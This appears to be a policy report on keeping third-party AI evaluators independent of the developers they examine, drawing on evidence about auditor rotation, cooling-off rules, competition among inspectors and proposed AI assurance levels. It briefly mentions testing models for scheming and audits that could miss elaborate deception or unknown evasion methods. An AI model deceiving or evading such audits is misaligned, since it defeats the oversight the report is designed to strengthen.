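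The two papers may well describe the same pattern, in which audits start out weaker and finish stronger. If auditors improve because they learn about the company, a forced change loses that knowledge. If they improve because the company can no longer reappoint them, a single non-renewable term would make audits better from the start. One way to tell is to check whether quality rises a little every year or jumps at the start of the last term.

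The second explanation matters for AI because it means that rotation can reduce dependence as well as familiarity. In the access model, an evaluator with b = 3, V = 10 and q = 0.5 keeps quiet because its expected loss from publishing, qV, is 5, which is more than b. If its term at the company is about to end for good, V might fall to 2, the value of the access it hopes to get from other developers. The expected loss is then 1, so it publishes. If it can return after a break, V stays higher, perhaps at 5. It still publishes, but the expected loss of 2.5 is only slightly less than b.

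In another Italian study, *Auditor tenure and auditor change*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2009) found that audit quality tended to improve after companies changed auditors voluntarily and to worsen after mandatory changes. Perhaps companies that chose to change were ending relationships that worked badly, while the law also ended ones that worked well.

Across all the countries and both kinds of rotation, the evidence is almost evenly divided. Of the 128 studies that Florio reviewed, 43 favoured rotation, 41 opposed it, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed. Studies of changing firms were more favourable where the law required the change, and the few experiments that simulated a change of firm did not find the harm that the tenure studies suggested. South African audit committee chairs who had changed firms early, before a new rule took effect, told researchers that the new auditor's fresh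 perspective was more valuable than they had expected and that losing the old auditor did less harm.

But this is not a reliable rule. In Indonesia and South Korea, audit quality fell while companies had to change audit firms and improved after the requirement ended. Florio also treats the Italian studies as broadly favourable, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of the 2015 paper by Cameran and colleagues. Researchers can interpret similar data in opposite ways, so counting favourable and unfavourable papers can't settle the question.

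The EU rule is newer, and there is less evidence on it. In the Netherlands, the rule became popular even with auditors, but accounts were more likely to contain errors in a newly appointed firm's first year. These firms also offered discounts to win prestigious clients, which may have made this worse. European officials had hoped that rotation would give smaller firms a chance to compete. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) described a significant fall in the number of auditors and audit firms, and a market still concentrated among a few firms. The rule may not have caused the decline, but it didn't bring in enough new firms to prevent it.

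### Why it matters who leaves

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied partner rotation in China using audit adjustments, the corrections that an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. These adjustments, most of which investors never see, measure the auditor's work more directly than published profits do. They were more frequent in the departing partner's last year before a mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to look through the files, and the new partner may have noticed things that the old one had missed.

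American partner rotation seems to do much less. Gipper and colleagues had confidential data on more than 17,900 yearly audits from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audit quality didn't decline as a partner approached the five-year limit, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The sample was large enough to detect quite small changes in accruals, so this is stronger evidence of a small effect than most null results. They suggest that five years may be short enough to keep quality from falling much, in which case the rule could be working even though quality changes little when a partner leaves.

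New partners at the American firms also put in extra hours in their first year to smooth the handover, and for large clients the next partner seems to have started learning the job before the old one left. This protects the firm's knowledge of the client but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

Two studies, each comparing partner and firm rotation within one country, had different results. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, cites research from Italy in which only changes of partner improved audit quality. In South Africa, only changes of firm altered what auditors disclosed about the hardest judgements in an audit. Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, interpret the recent literature as showing that changing firms has limited or negative effects on quality, while changing partners may strike a better balance. They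 know the subject well, but both helped write the critical 2015 study of Italy, so their view isn't wholly independent.

It makes sense that changing the partner and changing the firm have different results. A new partner at the same firm inherits the files, staff and methods, so little knowledge is lost. This reduces one person's familiarity with the company, but the new partner may not want to criticise a colleague, and the firm still depends on keeping the company as a client. A new firm has no reason to defend the old firm's judgements, and the old firm knows that a competitor will soon check its work. But the new firm has to learn about the company from the beginning. If the company chooses the new firm, it can choose a lenient one, and a forced change gives it a respectable excuse to get rid of a strict one.

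An AI evaluator's knowledge would probably be harder to replace than a financial auditor's. Accounting rules are much the same at every company, whereas an evaluator who has learned how Anthropic monitors its AI agents would have to learn a different system at OpenAI. But these systems change quickly, so some of the departing evaluator's knowledge would soon have been out of date anyway.

### Six evaluators and one developer

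Suppose that a developer needs two evaluators at a time, and that each may serve for three years and must then stay away for three. Organisations A and B serve in years one to three, C and D take over in years four to six, and A and B can then return. The number of eligible organisations the developer needs is

places × (years on + years off) ÷ years on = 2 × (3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4.

Term limits can leave too few eligible evaluators. Suppose six organisations do this kind of work, but one has taken investment from a rival developer, another sells consulting to the developer being evaluated, and a third helped to design the safeguards it would have to test. That leaves A, B and C. If A and B serve the first term, only C is eligible for the two places in year four. The developer can then manage with one evaluator, bring in one that has a conflict of interest, or keep A or B beyond the limit, and any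 of these defeats the purpose of the scheme.

A shorter break would reduce the number of organisations needed. With three years on and eighteen months off, the formula gives 2 × 4.5 ÷ 3 = 3, so three organisations are just enough if there is one changeover every eighteen months. That leaves no spare, so the scheme fails again if one organisation closes or turns out to have the wrong skills. Eighteen months is also a short time for friendships to fade.

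An evaluator that is taking a break from one developer can examine another elsewhere in the industry. If four developers each need two evaluators, eight organisations could do the work and swap developers every three years, as long as they had the right skills and no conflicts of interest. With only six organisations, some would have to examine two developers at once.

Developers could reasonably object that these exchanges put their trade secrets at risk. An evaluator that spent three years inside Anthropic and then moved to OpenAI would know a great deal that OpenAI's engineers would like to know. Even if it never disclosed a secret, what it had seen at Anthropic would influence the questions it asked at OpenAI, which would be useful for safety but could still hint at what Anthropic was doing.

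### Moving people or adding a second team

With so few organisations, it is easier to rotate people within them. METR has six employees working at Anthropic. If each served for three years and then stayed away for three, with two replaced each year, METR would need 12 suitable people. That is about a third of its staff of roughly 35, many of whom do other work. This would be difficult but possible, and the people on a break from Anthropic could examine other developers.

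With staggered terms like these, four of the six always know the company's systems. But newcomers learn about the company from colleagues who have already accepted its explanations. If the team decided two years ago that a certain kind of alarm was harmless, a new member will probably hear this in the first week and may never check it.

Gipper and colleagues' results suggest this is a real concern. A new lead partner made little difference on average, but when a new review partner or senior manager arrived at the same time, companies were more likely to correct their past accounts and auditors were more likely to report weaknesses in the companies' internal controls. Both effects could come from new team members who weren't committed to the old conclusions. But trouble at the company could also have caused both the change in the team and the corrections.

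A developer could get some of this benefit while keeping its regular evaluators. Every year or so, a second team with no ties to the company would examine some of the same evidence. It would write down its conclusions before reading the regular evaluators' report, since otherwise it might adopt their framing. The FDA study gives some support for this, because returning inspectors did better when somebody else had visited the plant in between.

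This might work better than replacement, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The embedded evaluator in an earlier example found 54% of the serious dangers. Suppose a newcomer, still learning the systems, saw evidence of only 60% and recognised 80% of what it saw. It would find 48%, so replacing the old evaluator would make things slightly worse at first. If both examined the company and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 0.46 × 0.52, or about 24%, and find 76%. If they shared the same blind spots, the newcomer would add much less.

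Charnock and colleagues suggest a less demanding option for organisations that can't spare enough people for rotation. Staff from the same organisation who don't work at the developer would periodically review the embedded evaluators' findings. These reviews should catch weak arguments, but the reviewers would mainly see what the evaluators chose to show them. They would also share the organisation's interest in keeping its access, so a team from another organisation would be a stronger check.

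There is no public sign that any AI evaluator has adopted a rotation rule or that any AI law requires one. Charnock and colleagues list rotation as an option, but their examples come from older industries. Accountants who evaluate AI could still face rotation rules, because California's AB 1405 lets them follow their profession's standards, some of which limit how long a partner may serve a client.

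A rotation rule sets a date after which an evaluator can't keep the work by being agreeable. OpenAI's short contracts with Apollo and Transluce are not rotation, because OpenAI can invite the same people back.

### Waiting before a change of job

A cooling-off period stops people from moving directly from an examining organization to a company it examines, or from the company to the organization. Temporarily barring examiners from joining the company can make them less dependent on it, because those who hope for a job there have to wait. A ban on examining a former employer deals more with familiarity and the awkwardness of judging one's own earlier work.

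In the United States, a senior bank examiner who was responsible for a particular bank for at least two months of their final year in the job may not work for that bank, or the company that owns it, for one year after leaving. The examiner can join a competing bank straight away.

The equivalent rule for auditors, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, restricts the firm instead of the person. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. The company can still hire the person, but it then has to find a new auditor, which gives both sides a reason to wait.

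Both rules would need changes to fit AI evaluators. The audit rule covers only a few senior jobs, and someone who leaves METR for Anthropic is more likely to become a researcher than the chief financial officer. The bank rule covers any job, but only at the bank that the person examined, so a similar rule would hardly restrict an evaluator who was happy to work for any frontier developer.

A one-year wait is also a fairly weak deterrent. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year, and a developer would pay $800,000 for a job that the evaluator expects to keep for four years. The move is worth an extra $2.4 million. If the wait takes up one of those four years, the move is still worth an extra $1.8 million, three quarters as much. The rule may deter more in practice, because nobody can enforce an unspoken promise of a job, and a year gives the company time to forget it or hire someone else.

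Proposals for AI go further than the old rules in some respects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit jobs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might have to wait before joining a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. AB 1405, by contrast, imposes a wait only on former employees who become auditors.

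Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods as a way to protect trade secrets, a purpose that can conflict with independence. A developer worried about leaks will want to stop its evaluators from joining rivals, but has no such reason to avoid hiring them itself. A contract that banned only moves to rivals would make evaluators more dependent on the company they assess, because it would be the only frontier developer still free to hire them. Any ban that covers competitors should therefore cover the assessed company for at least as long.

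These rules burden a small field in which many of the experts have worked for a developer. Suppose an evaluator with 35 staff recruits five people a year from frontier developers. If each recruit has to avoid only their old employer for a year, all five can start by examining other companies. If they have to avoid the whole industry for a year, a seventh of the staff can't evaluate any frontier developer at any given time, and some recruits would probably not take the job at all. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties would be impractical and undesirable, and they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts.

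A ban on leaving for a developer also makes evaluation a less attractive career. A young researcher may accept a nonprofit's salary partly because the experience could lead to a better-paid job at a developer. Some of these people might be tough evaluators, like the SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms, and a strict rule could deter them from becoming evaluators at all. Paying people during the waiting period would make the rule less of a deterrent. Ten people at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which a pooled fund could afford, though the money should not come from the company they examined.

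A narrower rule seems more sensible while experts are scarce. A former employee could work for an evaluator immediately, but would sell any shares in the old employer and not assess that company for a year or two. An evaluator who opened job talks with a developer would leave the assessment immediately and wait a year before starting there. Under this rule, METR would have lost one person from one project when a team member discussed a role at Anthropic. The rule would do little about friendships, because former colleagues still know each other after a year.

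## More evaluators, public evaluators and checks on their work

Outside assignment, rotation and strict conflict-of-interest rules all need spare evaluators, and there are very few. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 people, and METR has told the press it has about 35. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, CAISI, had far less.

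Money may no longer be the main limit on outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to cost several million dollars a year per company. If ten developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, the annual total would be $50 million. That is less than METR's recent $71 million in commitments, though METR may have to spread that over several years. It is harder to find people who can interpret a training log and have no stake in the results than to find the money.

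### Why a larger field would help

If only two organisations can test for scheming, it is hard to disqualify either over a conflict of interest, because only one would remain. With ten, a public body could turn away the three with the closest ties and still have seven to choose from.

A larger field could also catch more mistakes, but only if the newcomers think differently. Suppose each evaluator misses 40% of a company's serious dangers. If their mistakes are unrelated, two evaluators together miss 16% and four miss about 3%. Now suppose half of what each one misses is missed by everyone in the field, because they all learned what to look for from the same people. Two evaluators then miss 25% and four miss just over 20%. Hiring more people with the same background would barely reduce that figure.

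Recruits from other trades might help, such as people who test banks' computer security or investigate air accidents. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. This would add evaluators quickly, but a doctoral student in machine learning may well hope to work for a frontier developer.

### Rival garages in New York

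Growth has a less obvious danger, which is that companies can shop around. The best evidence comes from car inspections.

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test. A garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can pass a car that should fail and keep the owner's repair business, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

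Each extra rival raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after the adjustments. Only 7% of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points means that about 1 in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

Other results suggest that pass rates are higher in busy areas because stations compete for customers, rather than for some innocent reason. Stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect appeared only in cars built before 2001, which have a test that is easier to cheat. Pass rates at stations in their first year rose by about 0.29 points per rival, four times as much as at established stations. This is a warning for AI, because a new mandate would bring in many new evaluators looking for their first clients.

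The effect of one rival is small. Earlier research on an older kind of test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, so competition explains only part of the problem. In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for every garage, and revoked 66 licences, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop garages from competing on leniency.

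### A third credit-rating agency

For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Another agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Many policymakers expected the extra competition to improve ratings.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, the two older agencies rated companies 0.19 of a step higher on average, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step. Adjusting for each company's finances reduced the estimate to one in nine. Ratings also became less informative. Companies with "junk" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with good ratings where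 Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so companies can't have caused this simply by hiding their worst ratings. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from a poor record, but rivals reduce those profits. A bond can also take many years to default, so a lenient agency may go undetected for a long time. The delay could be even longer for a rare AI catastrophe.

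*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined this result, allowing for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, but the question remains open. The evidence from New York's garages is stronger because it includes stations with nothing to gain from leniency.

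The effect of a new rival also depends on who it is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* examined government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Agencies were also less inclined to inflate ratings to win business when regulators put more pressure on them.

Becker and Milbourn cite two markets where competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered, and competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and find out fairly soon whether the forecasts were right.

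### When growth makes evaluators stricter

The access model can show what separates the good cases from the bad ones. Without checks, an evaluator publishes a damaging finding only if b, the value of publishing, exceeds qV, the added chance of losing access times its value. Re-checks like those in Gujarat add an expected cost of hiding the finding: the chance of a check (c), times the chance that it exposes the evaluator (d), times the cost of exposure (L). The evaluator then publishes if

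b + c × d × L > qV.

Let b = 3 and V = 10, as before. A company with only two evaluators to choose from would struggle to replace one, so q might be 0.2. The expected loss from publishing is then 2, which is less than b, so the evaluator publishes. With ten evaluators, q might be 0.5. The expected loss rises to 5, which is more than b, so the evaluator keeps quiet unless there are checks. If c = 0.2, d = 0.5 and L = 30, checks raise the left side from 3 to 6, and the evaluator publishes. If a public body assigned the evaluators, q would stay low however many there were.

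So having more evaluators helps if companies can't shop for a lenient one, or if someone checks the results well enough to deter leniency. It also makes checking easier, because with only two evaluators, each could be checked only by its competitor.

The model leaves out familiarity, but a larger field helps with that too, by making it possible to find a second evaluator who has no friends at the company.

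### Ways to check an evaluator

Accreditation happens before the work starts. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, plus endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without the certificate could still do narrow technical jobs on an audit. Accreditation should exclude incompetent evaluators, who are a risk if a law suddenly creates demand for hundreds of audits. It does little about sympathy, because a person can pass an ethics exam and still trust an old colleague too much. California's registry of auditors will have the same limit.

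If an evaluator publishes its methods, outsiders can criticise how it reached its conclusion, but developers can also train their models to pass the test. An evaluator could instead register its questions and pass marks privately with an oversight body before it sees any results. That would make it harder to change the questions later to suit the company, and would help readers judge whether edits like those METR made after OpenAI's comments were harmless.

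A second evaluator can repeat the tests or judge the same evidence independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Frequent disagreement would show that the verdict depended heavily on the auditor, while agreement would be reassuring only if the auditors had different backgrounds.

Evaluators who disagree should publish their disagreement instead of negotiating a joint text. If two evaluators have to agree on every sentence, they could easily weaken a finding, just as the search for consensus could weaken findings at the New York Fed.

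Uninvited researchers are another check. They have no privileged access to lose, so V is close to zero for them, and many have never met the developers' staff. However, a company's terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", which would legally protect people who test in good faith, report their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information, and would stop companies from suspending their accounts. Companies could promise most of this without a new law, as many already do for people who report security flaws. But uninvited researchers can test only released products, so they can't check an embedded evaluator's claims about a company's internal systems.

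Auditors may need some protection too, since a company could sue over a report that lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues warn against making this protection too broad, because victims of an accident might then be unable to sue either the developer or the auditor.

### Inspecting the auditors

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. Since the reforms that followed Enron, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board have selected some of a firm's audits, gone through the files and reported what the auditors did wrong. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

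DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how audit firms responded to inspections. Auditors of large listed companies must say whether the companies' internal controls, their safeguards against errors and fraud, work properly. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm afterwards gave its clients more bad verdicts. The extra verdicts went to companies whose accounts did contain errors, which suggests that the auditors had improved and weren't just protecting themselves. The firms also charged higher fees, probably because they were doing more work.

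*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States by whether their countries let American inspectors in. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but its results agree with the American evidence.

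Inspection can also shrink a profession. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the reform. On average they were worse than the firms that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. Accounting had enough firms to absorb the loss, but if inspection drove even three weak organisations out of AI evaluation, the rest might be better but there would be fewer evaluators to check one another's work.

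Companies can influence the inspectors as well. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The lists came from people who had left the board to work for KPMG or hoped to do so. Politicians can also threaten the inspectors. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

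Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI that could accredit auditors and revoke their accreditation. It would pay higher salaries than the government, which would approve its standards. To reduce the risk of capture, many of the board's seats would go to people from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments would appoint members. These precautions are sensible, but most of the people qualified to inspect an AI audit already work for the developers or the evaluators. The inspectors would also need to see the evidence that a developer had redacted, and the developer could refuse unless a law required it to share that evidence.

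### What governments can do themselves

A public evaluator doesn't depend on a developer for its income. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examined who does the auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where accidents could harm many outsiders, the risks were uncertain, safety was expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market, since there was less to audit. Private auditors did more where there was a lot to audit, as with company accounts and radio equipment.

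Frontier AI mostly resembles the first group. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check companies' governance and security and run standard tests from outside. The public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, and gathering evidence on a single threat might take up to a dozen people.

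The paper describes what other industries do but doesn't measure whether it works. Aviation is one of its examples of strong public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work on the 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues conclude instead that private organisations should do most audits and governments should oversee them. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not give one institution so much power over AI. Both proposals would have a public body supervise the private auditors, but they differ on who should look inside the models.

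The British and American institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. They can also draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and hostile states, which no nonprofit can match. But neither can stop a release or force a company to hand over a model, so they depend on developers for access, just as METR does. The FRONTIER Act would give the US government more power through private verifiers and a new official, rather than by making CAISI a regulator.

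Pay is another limit on public evaluators. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers can pay several times as much. An official who hopes to work for one of them has the same conflict of interest as anybody at METR.

Public evaluators can be familiar with developers too, because governments that want experts have to recruit from the same small community as everyone else. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, once worked at OpenAI and later led AI safety at the American institute.

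A public evaluator also has to please ministers. When the British government renamed its institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, it said it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Later that year, the US Commerce Department told CAISI to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, as well as test models. An accountant would call that an advocacy threat, because CAISI has to judge the products of an industry whose interests it promotes abroad.

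A public evaluator with legal powers would probably still be the best protection against dependence on developers. It would be safer to have private evaluators as well, since they could publish a different conclusion and ministers couldn't easily silence both.

### The plan for an auditing profession

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for combining these pieces. They want audits to cover the whole company, since an auditor could approve its best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its own staff use. They also define four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers know how much an auditor checked:

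| Level | Length and main work | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an API, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts |
| 2: moderate | Months; repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff across departments | Hidden training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Waiting periods before job changes; income from several sources; published terms |
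| 3: high | Several years; may examine any system or decision | Very elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the company must pay |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Governments probably have to take part |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet possible when they wrote.

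The levels would help readers, who now often can't tell whether "evaluated by an outside organisation" means two weeks with an API or three months inside the company. But the independence rules are weakest at level 1, where familiarity does most harm. The auditor there mostly takes the company's word, and so has to decide whom to believe. An auditor at level 3 could have close friends at the company and still find a hidden training run in the records. It would make more sense to apply strict rules on personal ties at every level, especially since they cost much less than deeper access.

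Financial independence rules are also hard to meet in such a small industry. Other professions start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there are barely that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also work for other kinds of company. They would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, but let people who recently worked there do narrow technical work under supervision. That is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce.

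Who should pay is the central question, and they list options such as insurers and levies without choosing one. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. That date is near, but Illinois has passed a law under which the developer pays its auditor, and Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture directly.

The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work from the plan. Not every author endorses all of it. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says he plans for it to run trial audits and develop tools and standards, but not to become a large auditor. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, which he calls an early "bronze standard", and he wants a stricter "gold standard" to follow.

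AVERI also expects to do some of the work of an oversight board, using only "soft pressure". No official body exists, and somebody needs to start. But AVERI belongs to the same forum as the evaluators it would judge. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Several AI developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. No donor provides most of its money, and Brundage names the organisations involved, which is more than many evaluators disclose. AVERI could reasonably draft the rules for inspecting auditors, but a body with fewer ties to the auditors should carry out the inspections.
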